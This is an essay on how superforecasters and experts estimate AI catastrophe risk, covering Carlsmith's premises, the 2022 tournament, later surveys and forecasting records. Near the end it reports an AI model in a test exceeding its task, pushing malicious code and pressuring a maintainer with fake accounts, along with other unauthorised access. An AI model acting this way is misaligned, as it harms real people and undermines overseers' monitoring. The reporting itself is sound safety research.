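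The same dispute returned after Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. A philosophy blogger who writes as Bentham's Bulldog split their argument into five stages and arrived at a 2.6% chance of doom. He knew about the fallacy and said he had estimated each stage on the explicit assumption that the earlier ones had happened. He argued that Trump's later stages became very likely once Trump got through the first three, but he saw no such link between building AI agents, failing to align them and failing to shut them down. Max Harms, an alignment researcher at MIRI, replied that telling yourself you have conditioned on the earlier stages does not mean you have. He also showed how easily the method can produce frightening estimates. If humanity has a 99% chance of surviving superintelligence in each of the next hundred years, there is a 63% chance that it won't last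 the century.

### The argument over 80%

Carlsmith's figure for Incentives has attracted more scorn than his others. In a later LessWrong discussion, Yudkowsky described it as only an 80% chance that anyone would try to build agentic AI, and treated the overall 5% estimate as a case of the fallacy. Another commenter pointed out that the premise is narrower, since it requires strong incentives and concerns APS systems rather than AI agents in general. Yudkowsky accepted the correction.

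The commenter would have given the premise 90% or perhaps 95%, but no higher, because some other kind of AI just outside the definition might be more competitive by the time APS systems are possible. A third participant thought even that was too much doubt and offered to bet on it, arguing that more than $1 billion of spending a year towards such systems should count as a strong incentive. The commenter had a much larger sum in mind, and Carlsmith never set a threshold in the report.

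The disputed probability of strong incentives to build APS systems has little effect on the total. Raising it to 100% would increase Carlsmith's total from 5.1% to 6.4%, and the panel had already put it at 90%. The commenter and Yudkowsky agreed on a more serious point, that AI could take over even without such incentives, so the premise may not belong in the chain.

### Do the premises rise and fall together?

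In 2023 a LessWrong user looked for signs of the fallacy in the probabilities given by Carlsmith's reviewers. For 13 of the 15 possible pairs of premises, reviewers who gave one premise a high probability also tended to give the other a high one. If positive and negative correlations were equally likely for each pair, the chance of two or fewer negatives would be only 0.4%. One possible explanation is that a few general beliefs shape all of a person's answers. Someone who expects sudden jumps in capability, for instance, will give higher probabilities to both Alignment Difficulty and Disempowerment. People rarely revise such general beliefs when they imagine an earlier premise coming true, so their later estimates stay too close to their first impressions.

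The correlations don't show this because they compare different people, while the fallacy concerns whether one person's later answers take account of the earlier premises. Kokotajlo gave high figures almost throughout, and Thorstad gave several very low ones. Both might have conditioned perfectly on the earlier premises and still disagreed about nearly all of them, which is enough to produce positive correlations.

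The 0.4% is wrong too, because it treats the 15 correlations as 15 independent coin tosses when they all come from the same ten or so people. For example, Thorstad's very low figures for Incentives, Alignment Difficulty and Disempowerment raise all three correlations among those premises. The user also had to fill in Soares's missing answers. Splitting his combined 95% figures evenly made him a high scorer on every premise. The user warned readers to put almost no trust in the test.

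In a rough version of the calculation, using plain percentages for the 20 superforecasters who answered every premise, only 6 of the 15 correlations are positive. The same method gives 12 of 15 for the reviewers other than Soares and Anonymous 2. Superforecasters who found one premise likely were not generally the ones who found the others likely. So they don't seem to have applied a single overall attitude to AI, although each could still have estimated the conditional probabilities badly in their own way.

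### Asking about AGI instead

Open Philanthropy commissioned four supplementary questions about when AGI would arrive and whether it would end in disaster. These questions skip most of the steps in Carlsmith's argument. The table compares the panel's final medians to the probabilities the Future Fund published with its prize competition.

| Question | Panel | Future Fund |
|---|---|---|
| AGI by 2043 | 12% | 20% |
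| AGI by 2070 | 40% | no figure |
| AGI by 2100 | 60% | 60% |
| Extinction, or drastic loss of humanity's future potential, through losing control of AGI, if AGI exists by 2070 | 6% | 15% |

The panel's last question set a deadline of 2200 for the catastrophe, but the fund's version had none. The fund had offered a prize for arguments that would lower its own estimate from 15% to below 7%, so the panel's 6% was low enough to matter to it. Even so, the fund's estimate is only 2.5 times the panel's, whereas the product of Carlsmith's six probabilities is about 25 times the product of the panel's.

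The panel gave AGI by 2070 a 40% chance and Timelines, which has the same date, 80%. *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* notes that the two forecasts are technically compatible because the thresholds differ. The fund thought of AGI as cheap AI that can fully replace human labour. An APS system has to beat the best humans only at some tasks that bring power, so it could still be unable to do other jobs, such as plumbing. Timelines is also only about whether building such systems will be possible and affordable, while the AGI questions are about whether AGI will exist.

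Together the two answers imply at least a 40% chance that in 2070 people could build APS systems but AGI would not exist. Carlsmith wondered whether the different definitions justify such a large gap. Definitions can change forecasts a lot. According to *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines*, another group of superforecasters gave a 50% chance of "advanced AI" by 2060 but only a 13% chance of AGI by 2070 when the question required cheap AI that could replace human workers.

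The panel's 40% for AGI and 6% for catastrophe multiply to 2.4%, which is more than twice its direct estimate for Carlsmith's scenario and over ten times the product of its probabilities for the six premises. Critics of multiplying would expect two steps to give a higher answer than six, but the questions also differ in what they cover. The 2.4% includes disasters as late as 2200 and doesn't require the trillion dollars of damage or the other conditions of Carlsmith's scenario. It is also another product of medians. If most of the panel's worry concerned the 130 years after 2070, its members could have given all of these answers without committing any fallacy.

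## What other superforecaster panels said about AI catastrophe

Good Judgment's panel gave 1% for a scenario made up of six premises, so the way Carlsmith set out the argument may have influenced its answer. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022, other superforecasters answered a single question about whether AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and their median probability was 0.38%. The multiple-stage fallacy is therefore a poor explanation for this low figure, although some participants reportedly borrowed Carlsmith's chain of premises and put in their own numbers.

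### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute held the tournament from June to October 2022. Philip Tetlock, whose earlier research first identified superforecasters, helps run the institute. The participants were 89 superforecasters and 80 experts in fields such as AI, nuclear war and biological threats. The table gives the medians for AI, as reported by the Forecasting Research Institute and Rose Hadshar. Catastrophe means that AI kills more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction means that it reduces the human population below 5,000.

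| Outcome and group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe, superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Catastrophe, AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Extinction, superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| Extinction, AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

The AI experts' median probability of catastrophe by 2100 is 5.6 times the superforecasters', and their median probability of extinction is 7.9 times as high. Most of the disagreement is so about whether AI will kill some 800 million people. Dividing medians is only a rough guide, but it suggests that superforecasters expected about 18% of such catastrophes to end in extinction and AI experts 25%.

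Good Judgment's panel and Carlsmith disagreed most about what would follow a trillion dollars of damage. The two findings are compatible, because 800 million deaths would be far worse than a trillion dollars of damage. Superforecasters may be unusually confident that people will contain an AI disaster after it does that much damage but before it kills that many people. This difference in severity also makes Carlsmith's 14% for his first four premises a poor match for the tournament's catastrophe figures, although the institute and Hadshar list them side by side.

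Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, explained the procedure in *#200*, a podcast episode by Rodriguez and Harris (2024). Participants first made forecasts alone. Superforecasters and experts then worked in separate teams, which the organisers later merged into mixed teams. Finally, each team saw the other teams' forecasts. Participants could revise their figures at every stage and had to explain them, and their explanations ran to more than five million words.

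Because the promise of a bonus in 2100 would do little to motivate forecasters, the organisers paid participants on the distant questions for correctly predicting what superforecasters and experts would say, a method called reciprocal scoring. Karger and his collaborators had tried it on 1,500 members of the public, using short-term questions. People paid to match superforecasters' answers did about as well as people paid for accuracy, and both groups did better than people with no such incentive. The medians in the table, however, are of participants' own stated beliefs, and no payment depended on whether those beliefs were accurate.

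The participants who were best at predicting other people's answers gave lower estimates of risk. The median for AI extinction by 2100 was 0.088% among the top fifth of superforecasters (16 people) and 0.24% among the top fifth of AI experts (only five). This supports low figures less than it seems to, because superforecasters outdid experts at this task only in predicting other superforecasters. The two groups were about equally good at predicting experts. The institute and Hadshar note that superforecasters are a fairly small social group who have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts with one another.

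### How much arguing took place

The tournament offered participants money for persuading others, but few changed their minds. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, suggest that participants looked for evidence to confirm what they already thought because they would never be embarrassed by being proved wrong about 2100. They point out that the people most worried about AI gave extreme forecasts for the long term but not the short term, and overestimated how worried others were. But the superforecasters did not change their minds either, and they faced no more risk of embarrassment than the experts did.

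Some participants' simpler explanation was that there was little real debate. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* quotes Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who was more worried about AI than most. He thought the organisers had spread the discussion too thinly over 59 questions. Many superforecasters suspected that recent progress in AI was hype, and he couldn't get them to look closely enough to see why he disagreed. He also didn't notice anyone with substantial expertise in machine learning, though he dealt with only a small fraction of the participants.

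Others described similar problems in the comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. One often waited more than a week for feedback and by then had forgotten nearly everything about the question. Another kept wanting to set up calls because written comments seemed a poor way to discuss such complicated topics. The dropout rate was 51% among experts and 19% among superforecasters.

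Karger partly agrees. He found some of the conversations he read excellent, while others felt like "two 10-year-olds arguing about something they didn't really understand". He thinks the dropouts are a big problem for measuring how much people changed their minds, but not for the final medians, because he thinks the people who left would not have changed their answers much.

The complaints mostly weaken the tournament as a test of whether argument persuades people. Its medians still show what 88 superforecasters thought, but the experts' forecasts are harder to interpret. Karger calls the experts a convenience sample. About 42% of them had attended a meetup of effective altruists, a movement that takes existential risk unusually seriously, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. The gap between the groups may therefore partly reflect which experts signed up.

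The tournament ended a month before ChatGPT's release. The institute went back to a few of the forecasters in May 2023, after GPT-4 came out, and according to Astral Codex Ten, most of them did not want to change their answers.

### Eleven sceptics and eleven worried people

In April and May 2023, the institute ran a smaller follow-up to its tournament, on AI alone. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues) describes this "adversarial collaboration", in which people who disagree work together to find out why. The eleven sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, had all put the probability of extinction from AI below 1% in the tournament and had argued their case well. The eleven concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalists whom the organisers expected to give probabilities above 10%. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, recommended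 some of them.

The organisers chose both groups for their opinions, so they were bound to disagree. The sceptics' median is therefore not new evidence about what superforecasters in general believe.

Participants estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The definition was narrower than Carlsmith's, covering extinction or a collapse that keeps either the population below one million or the world economy below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years.

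| | Sceptics, start | Sceptics, end | Concerned, start | Concerned, end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 0.1% | 0.12% | 25% | 20% |
| Mean | 0.54% | 0.46% | 28.4% | 23.8% |
| Lowest | 0.0000001% | 0.0001% | 4% | 2.4% |
| Highest | 3% | 2% | 65% | 55% |

Lack of effort is a less convincing explanation this time. Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. Every two weeks, each participant had a call with someone from the other side, and the two had to summarise each other's views. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised them, but three of the six said they did so because policymakers and the public had begun to take AI risk more seriously, a reason that did not come from the sceptics' arguments.

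Rosenberg and colleagues concluded that the groups understood each other well. But a commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the project pointed out that the sceptics, when describing the concerned group's position, left out the first point in that group's own account, which was that survival requires many things to go right, some of them unlikely. Soares made the same point against Carlsmith's premises, so the sceptics may have missed an argument that matters a good deal here.

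### What would change their minds

The participants' main task was to find "cruxes", questions that would mostly be settled by 2030 and whose answers would shift their estimates for 2100. They and the organisers came up with about 250 ideas. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find that a model could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down.

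Even this would probably not bring the sides much closer. For the pair of opponents the organisers treated as typical, the expected gap would shrink from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5. Sceptics gave such a finding only about a 1% chance, but if it happened, their estimate of existential catastrophe would rise from 0.1% to 1%. The concerned group would become less worried if there were no such finding by 2030.

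The sceptics generally distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps but said that real demonstrations of dangerous behaviour would make them more concerned. If members of Good Judgment's panel expected governments to react the same way to a trillion dollars of damage, that would help explain their 5% probability for Disempowerment.

The two groups were mostly uncertain about different things. The concerned participants' top cruxes tended to be about alignment research, while the sceptics' were about lethal technologies and AI systems that sought power in harmful ways. Both groups would also find it very informative to learn that their own peers had changed their minds.

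### Longer horizons and wider definitions

The sceptics gave a 1% chance that AI would kill more than 60% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100, about eight times their figure for existential catastrophe. The concerned group gave 32%. The sceptics' figure for existential catastrophe may be lower partly because killing everyone is hard. In the 2022 tournament, forecasters had argued that millions of people live in very remote places and that an AI system would gain little by hunting them down. This is a good reason to doubt extinction, but it matters little for Carlsmith's scenario, in which billions of people could survive and still have permanently lost power. The sceptics might have given a higher probability under his definition.

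The sceptics also expected slower change. Both groups thought AI would probably surpass humans at more than 95% of economically relevant kinds of thinking by 2100 (the sceptics gave this a 90% probability, the concerned group 88%). But the concerned group's median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450.

This is the project's closest question to Carlsmith's Disempowerment premise, although participants did not have to think of the change as bad. Someone who expects the change in 2450 will give a low probability for 2070 even if they have little faith in governments or safety research. If members of Good Judgment's panel thought the same way, their 5% for Disempowerment may be low in large part because of the deadline.

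The two groups nearly agreed about the next thousand years. The sceptics gave a 30% chance, and the concerned group 40%, that AI would cause at least one of several very bad outcomes, including extinction, the loss of half the population and a severe fall in human well-being. This question differed in the outcome as well as the date, so the narrower gap can't be attributed entirely to the longer horizon.

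A survey after the 2022 tournament isolates the effect of the date better, because its questions for both dates were about extinction. Participants had to assume that AGI would exist by 2070. Superforecasters gave a 1% chance of human extinction by 2100 and 3% by 2200, while AI experts gave 6% and 7%. The experts' estimate was therefore six times the superforecasters' for 2100 and a little over twice theirs for 2200.

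Good Judgment's panel gave 6% for a similar question with the same condition and the same 2200 deadline. One would expect this to be higher than the tournament superforecasters' 3%, because it also counts futures in which humanity survives but loses most of its potential. The 6% also gives some idea of how much risk the panel's 1% for 2070 leaves out. The panel put AGI by 2070 at 40%, so even if Carlsmith's scenario could happen only in those worlds, a 1% chance overall would be a 2.5% chance within them. More than half of the 6% would then have to come from later disasters or from ones that don't fit his six premises.

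Superforecasters can assign a low probability to AI catastrophe this century without regarding AI as safe. One of the sceptics wrote that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk". Superforecasters and experts both gave AI the largest share when the tournament asked them to divide an extra $10,000 among efforts to prevent existential risks.

### Surveys since 2025

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes the institute's monthly surveys about AI, which include AI experts, 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public. Unlike a one-time tournament, the panel follows the same people over three years, so it can show how their views change as AI improves.

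In the survey's ninth wave, in 2026, participants estimated the chance of an event that kills more than 10% of the world's population, first from any cause and then from AI directly, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*. The 2022 tournament used the same 10% threshold. Participants also forecast a smaller AI disaster, losses from cybercrime, the decline of democracy in large economies, and when a major government would restrict the release of an AI model. The smaller disaster and the government restriction are closer to the events that Carlsmith's later premises depend on, but the survey does not link them in a chain.

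No later exercise has been found that asked superforecasters about the six premises. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) divides AI catastrophe into four stages of its own and gives probabilities for them labelled "Superforecasters", which combine to 0.38%. That total equals the tournament's median for extinction. The stage figures are illustrative, since according to the paper nobody was known to have asked experts to estimate the four stages. Good Judgment's panel therefore remains the main source for which steps of the argument superforecasters doubt.

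### What agreement between the panels can show

Three groups made up mostly of superforecasters have put the probability of an AI catastrophe this century at 1% or less, each using its own definition of catastrophe. This makes it unlikely that Good Judgment's result was due only to who was on its panel or to Carlsmith's format. But the groups were not independent. The nine superforecasters in the 2023 collaboration came from the 2022 tournament. Good Judgment's first round, held in September 2022 while the tournament was still running, drew on the same small community. Some people may have taken part in both, but Carlsmith published the panel's answers without names, so outsiders can't tell how many did.

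Even if the panels had no members in common, their members would share the habits that short-term questions reward. Rosenberg and colleagues found that the sceptics started from the assumption that the world changes slowly. If that assumption is wrong about AI, more superforecasters will repeat the mistake, so their forecasts could agree and still be wrong.

The figures are also less comparable than they seem, because they measure different outcomes. The panel's 1% is for permanent disempowerment by one particular route by 2070, and the tournament's 0.38% is for a population below 5,000 by 2100. The two are consistent, but many other pairs of numbers would have been too. Estimates of small probabilities also depend on how the question is asked. When the institute asked members of the public about extinction in odds instead of percentages, their estimates fell by six orders of magnitude. One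 of its employees expected a smaller effect among superforecasters, which seems likely, but even a much smaller effect could exceed the difference between 0.38% and 1%.

Other people with good forecasting records are more worried. In March 2026, forecasters on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, put the chance of human extinction or near-extinction by 2100 at 5% and attributed about 3 percentage points of that to AI, according to *The Economics of p(doom)*. The AI figure is about the same as the estimate from the tournament's AI experts and eight times the estimate from its superforecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports no correlation between tournament participants' short-term accuracy and their beliefs about existential risk.

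## The forecasters' record on AI and how much weight their figures deserve

Nobody can score the panel's forecasts on Carlsmith's premises yet, but superforecasters have answered many other questions about AI, some of which have resolved. On those, the superforecasters mostly expected slower progress than occurred, and on several they were less accurate than people who work on AI.

The 2022 tournament on existential risk included both short-term and long-term questions, and 38 of the 172 had resolved by mid-2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* compares the forecasts with the outcomes. The table shows the probability each group assigned to the actual outcome of each of four AI questions.

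| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The experts were too cautious as well, but they gave each outcome between two and four times the superforecasters' probability. If the two groups are treated as rival theories of AI progress, each outcome favours the experts by the ratio of the two probabilities. Multiplied together, the ratios come to

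2.3 × 3.5 × 2.2 × 3.7 ≈ 65.

The four questions were not independent, because rapid improvement in language models affected all of them. Odds of 65 to 1 in the experts' favour therefore overstate the evidence. If the four results are counted as a single surprise, the odds are about 3 to 1.

Superforecasters were no less accurate than experts across the 38 questions as a whole. Both groups were too optimistic about climate technology, the experts more so. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. Expecting slow change made the superforecasters' forecasts more accurate on hydrogen, although it had made them less accurate on AI.

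Individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the rules did well partly because many questions concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that did not happen. Taking the median of many forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, though not enough to beat the trend rule. This improvement is a reason to prefer the panel's medians to any one member's answers.

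Participants' accuracy on the resolved questions did not correlate with their views on long-term risk, so it does not show whether the superforecasters' 0.38% or the AI experts' 3% is the better estimate of the probability of extinction from AI by 2100. However, the accuracy scores covered carbon capture and nuclear weapons as well as AI, so they could have hidden a correlation that exists only for AI questions.

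Professional forecasters had underestimated AI before. In 2021 the machine-learning professor Jacob Steinhardt started a contest to predict AI scores on the MATH and MMLU benchmarks, using forecasters from the company Hypermind, and he ran a follow-up for 2023. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that Hypermind's forecasters missed by the widest margins, but *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) says that experts did even worse. Both reviews found that forecasters and experts underestimated AI progress.

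Forecasters' tendency to underestimate AI progress may be specific to benchmarks. A staff member at Open Philanthropy analysed a Metaculus prize tournament and found that forecasters had underestimated benchmark scores but overestimated growth in computing power, research output and, to a lesser extent, economic indicators.

### Forecasts made since 2025

The institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) provides a newer record. Its questions cover more than benchmarks, and events have already overtaken, or nearly overtaken, these four.

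| Question | Superforecasters' median | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at the end of 2026 | $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Longest software task, in human working time, that AI completes 80% of the time by the end of 2026 | 3.5 hours | 3.1 hours by May 2026 |
| When AI beats superforecasters on the ForecastBench test | 2028 | Statistically level by July 2026 |
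| AI solves, or substantially helps to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2030 | 20.5% | OpenAI announced an AI solution to one in September 2026; formal acceptance could take several years |

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, concluded that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated the previous 18 months of AI progress the most. AI experts did better but also expected slower progress than occurred. Todd had argued in 2025 that AGI might well arrive by 2030, so he had a reason to favor this conclusion, but he counts several of his own forecasts among the misses. He also credits most forecasters with correctly predicting that AI would not yet have large effects on GDP or employment.

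The mathematics question shows how much a forecaster's score can depend on the question's rules. The Clay Mathematics Institute waits at least two years after a solution is published before awarding a Millennium prize. In Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, Dan Mayland says he found this rule and so gave only 2% for 2027, but 40% for 2030. His 2% will probably score very well, although OpenAI announced its solution more than a year before that deadline. Reading the rules closely is a forecasting skill, but Carlsmith's premises have no such rules.

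The delay also explains some of the low forecasts for 2030, while others rested on doubts about the technology. According to LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), many sceptics thought the problems needed deep conceptual breakthroughs that the current kind of AI could not produce. One expert said AI seemed unable to do such creative mathematics "at all".

ForecastBench is harder to interpret. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters and that one ranked above them on questions taken from prediction markets. But the superforecasters gave their answers in 2024, and the institute has to adjust for the difficulty of newer questions. A few months earlier, Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* had objected that many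 of the questions favour whoever can process the most data, and that the long-range questions requiring more judgment had yet to resolve. Good Judgment sells human forecasts, but its point about long-range questions is fair and applies equally to its own panel's answers about 2070.

People who follow AI closely have done better on benchmarks, though not on everything. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes a survey of 421 people, three quarters of whom gave more than a 10% chance that AI able to do every job would lead to something like human extinction. Their median forecast for FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, was 40%, and the best model scored 40.7%. Their forecasts were 20 points too low for a cybersecurity test and seven points too high for a programming test.

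The same group expected leading AI companies to have $16 billion of annualised revenue at the end of 2025, but the actual figure was $30.4 billion. They also expected 2% of Americans to name computers or technological change as the country's most important problem, and only about 0.6% did. Public alarm might lead governments to restrain AI, so this error has some bearing on Carlsmith's later premises. Respondents who expected AI to surpass humans at all work by 2030 were no more accurate than those who expected it later.

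### From 12% by 2043 to a median of 2047

Good Judgment's panel gave AGI a 12% chance of arriving by 2043. Three years after that forecast, LEAP's superforecasters gave a median year of 2047 in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. The change is smaller than these figures make it look, because the 2047 figure assumes that AGI arrives before 2100 and the two groups were asked about different things.

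| | Good Judgment's panel, 2023 | LEAP superforecasters, April–May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard for AGI | Roughly, AI that can cheaply do any job a human can | AI that beats 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour |
| Probability by 2043 | 12% | No figure |
| Probability by 2047 | No figure | About 40% (calculated) |
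| Probability by 2100 | 60% | 80% |

The 40% is the 80% chance of AGI this century multiplied by the 50% chance that, if it arrives this century, it does so by 2047. This is another product of medians, so it is only approximate. If we don't assume that AGI will arrive, the year by which it becomes more likely than not must be later than 2047.

The institute published more detail for the experts. Assuming AGI arrives this century, their median year was 2050, and they gave a 25% chance that it arrives by 2039. Drawing a straight line between those two points and multiplying by the experts' 80% probability of AGI this century gives about a 27% chance by 2043. The superforecasters' figure would probably be slightly higher, more than twice the earlier panel's 12%.

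Some of that increase must come from leaving out physical work. Other details push the date back, such as the question asking when most LEAP panelists will agree that AGI exists, since experts can take a long time to agree. A footnote to the institute's summary also gives a different standard, top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical tasks, so it is somewhat unclear what the years refer to.

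People who answered the same question twice provide a better measure of changing views. In summer 2025 and again in spring 2026, LEAP asked how important AI would be by 2040, on a scale where 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, and 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity. The superforecasters' average rose from 7.50 to 7.89 and the experts' from 7.86 to 8.06, so the gap between them halved in nine months. On one question, about when AI will reliably complete eight-hour software tasks, superforecasters now give an earlier date (2028) than the experts (2030).

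The panel that reviewed Carlsmith's premises gave its last answers in spring 2023. Its members would probably give Timelines a higher probability today, and some may have changed their minds about the rest of the argument.

### Timelines and Incentives in late 2026

Today's AI agents meet much of Carlsmith's definition of an APS system. Scientific research is one of his examples of a task that brings significant power. The solution OpenAI announced in September concerns the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, and Todd reports that AI had solved hundreds more important open problems by October. Whether pure mathematics brings "significant power" is debatable, but a system that can do original research at this level at least comes close to the advanced capability Carlsmith requires.

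Agents also make and carry out plans, as they do in the software tasks lasting several hours. Strategic awareness is harder to judge because Carlsmith never says how accurately a system must model power when it plans. Current models can discuss how companies, governments and armies gain power, but a strict reader could still deny that any existing system qualifies. Yet the Timelines premise requires only that such systems become possible and affordable by 2070, more than four decades away, so the panel's 80% now looks low.

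The superforecasters already put the incentives premise at 90%, and commercial use supports a high figure. Anthropic was earning around $65 billion a year by September 2026, on Todd's figures. This includes money from people who only want a chatbot, so it overstates the demand for agents. A more specific sign is that since December 2025 more than 70 agent platforms have adopted Agent Skills, a shared format for giving agents specialised knowledge, according to AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026).

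Customers want AI systems that can finish long tasks without supervision, and few ask for systems that understand power. But the models that do such tasks best learned from vast amounts of human writing, including writing about politics, business and war. They come to understand power as a side effect, just as the tables in Carlsmith's example are flammable because they are made of wood. Developers could still turn to narrower systems, but they currently have little commercial reason to.

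### A misaligned agent in a July 2026 test

A test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, produced a small example of the behaviour in Carlsmith's later premises. AISI asked Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated computer network. AISI had deliberately left internet access on, and the model ran without the safeguards on Anthropic's generally released models. In nine of 43 runs, the model took actions outside the exercise that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

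In the worst case, the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer to accept the code. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) says no real-world harm resulted.

The model might have acted on a mistaken belief that everything it met was part of the simulation. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested this explanation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* by recreating the situation in a simulation. Mythos 5 often reasoned that the people it was targeting were not real, but its reasons were invalid. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Models from other developers gave similar results, though the problem was most prominent in Mythos 5.

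This conduct fits Carlsmith's description of misaligned behaviour fairly well. The model could do what its testers wanted, but it pursued the goal by means they had not allowed. It also tried to gain influence over other people's software, which is a modest kind of power. The case gives only limited support to the panel's 58% for Alignment Difficulty, because one model's failure does not show how much harder a safe version would be to build.

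It is weaker evidence about High-Impact Failures, which requires a trillion dollars of damage from deployed systems, because it happened in a test without the usual safeguards and did no damage. The changes that followed are more informative. AISI no longer leaves internet access on as standard in its cyber tests and has strengthened its monitoring. AI Forecast Ledger records that in October 2026 OpenAI said it had stopped training its leading models on the live internet because of "significant risks". Someone who expects people to learn from small accidents can point to these changes.

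A pessimist can point out that one of the other break-ins went unnoticed for about seven months. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four earlier incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems during tests, because a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. The company's first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, missed one of the four, which dated from January and came to light only in August. A wider scan of some 481 million transcripts found no others as serious. Anthropic did look hard and publish what it found, but Järviniemi and colleagues add that invalid justifications could make models harder to monitor.

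None of these incidents tests the Disempowerment premise. Switching off a system in a test is much easier than regaining control of systems that have done a trillion dollars of damage and that millions of businesses may depend on.

### Why missing capability matters most for Timelines

The superforecasters' clearest errors concern how soon AI would be able to do something. The Timelines premise is about this, and the panel had already given it 80%. If it were certain, with every other answer unchanged, the panel's overall probability would rise from 1% to 1.25%. Making Incentives certain as well would raise it to about 1.4%, still well below Carlsmith's 5%.

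The 5% for Disempowerment matters far more, and benchmark scores hardly test it. It is conditional on deployed APS systems having already done enormous damage, so it depends mostly on whether governments, companies and armies could stop them. A forecaster might have badly underestimated AI's mathematical ability and still be right about that.

Mayland separates AI capability from its use when forecasting driverless taxis. He compares capability to a battery that charges quickly but discharges slowly, because regulation, manufacturing and city-by-city approval hold back its use. He expected driverless cars to provide 2.2% of American ride-hailing trips in 2027, against the experts' median of 7.3%. The GDP and employment forecasts, where expecting little change proved right, are consistent with his view, but the revenue forecasts are not, since businesses paid for AI faster than superforecasters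 expected.

Errors about capability can still affect forecasts for the later premises indirectly. Someone who expected gradual progress may have assumed there would be years between the first serious accident and the first system able to take over, and faster progress would shorten that time. Epoch AI also mentions a study where superforecasters and biology experts drastically underestimated how much AI could help people with dangerous biological work. That error is more relevant to High-Impact Failures than a wrong forecast of a mathematics score, because it concerns the harm AI can enable.

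Because of the 2070 deadline, a forecaster who was wrong only about dates could also give too low a figure for Disempowerment. Suppose a panel member pictured the trillion dollars of damage happening in 2055 and gave a 5% chance that humans would lose power in the remaining 15 years. If the damage happened in 2035 instead, the same yearly risk would run for 35 years and add up to about 11%. The constant yearly risk is only an illustration, since the danger might be concentrated in the first months or fall as people recovered control.

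### The dispute over deference

Thomas Larsen, who wrote the scenario *AI 2027* with Lifland, Kokotajlo and others, thinks that superforecasters' views on AI risk should lead to "basically no update". He would defer to people who have a good record in the field in question, or whose field has strongly selected them for being right, as mathematics does. He would also defer to people who regularly change his mind with sound arguments, or who are honest and much smarter than he is. He thinks superforecasters meet none of these conditions on AI.

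His best evidence is the superforecasters' record on benchmarks. When he wrote, he knew of no systematic superforecaster predictions about AI's effects on the real world, but he doubted such predictions would have been good. LEAP's revenue forecasts now support that doubt, but its GDP and employment forecasts do not. He also says the leaders of the 2025 survey seemed to be AI risk specialists, though he admits he would be more likely to notice people he knows.

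Larsen had talked to only a few superforecasters about AI. He mainly heard arguments such as that new technologies rarely cause extinction. He thinks this is the wrong comparison because very capable AI is more like a new, smarter species than like another technology. The fate of species that met a more intelligent competitor suggests a higher probability of disaster than the low one suggested by past inventions. A forecaster's record on elections does not show which comparison is right.

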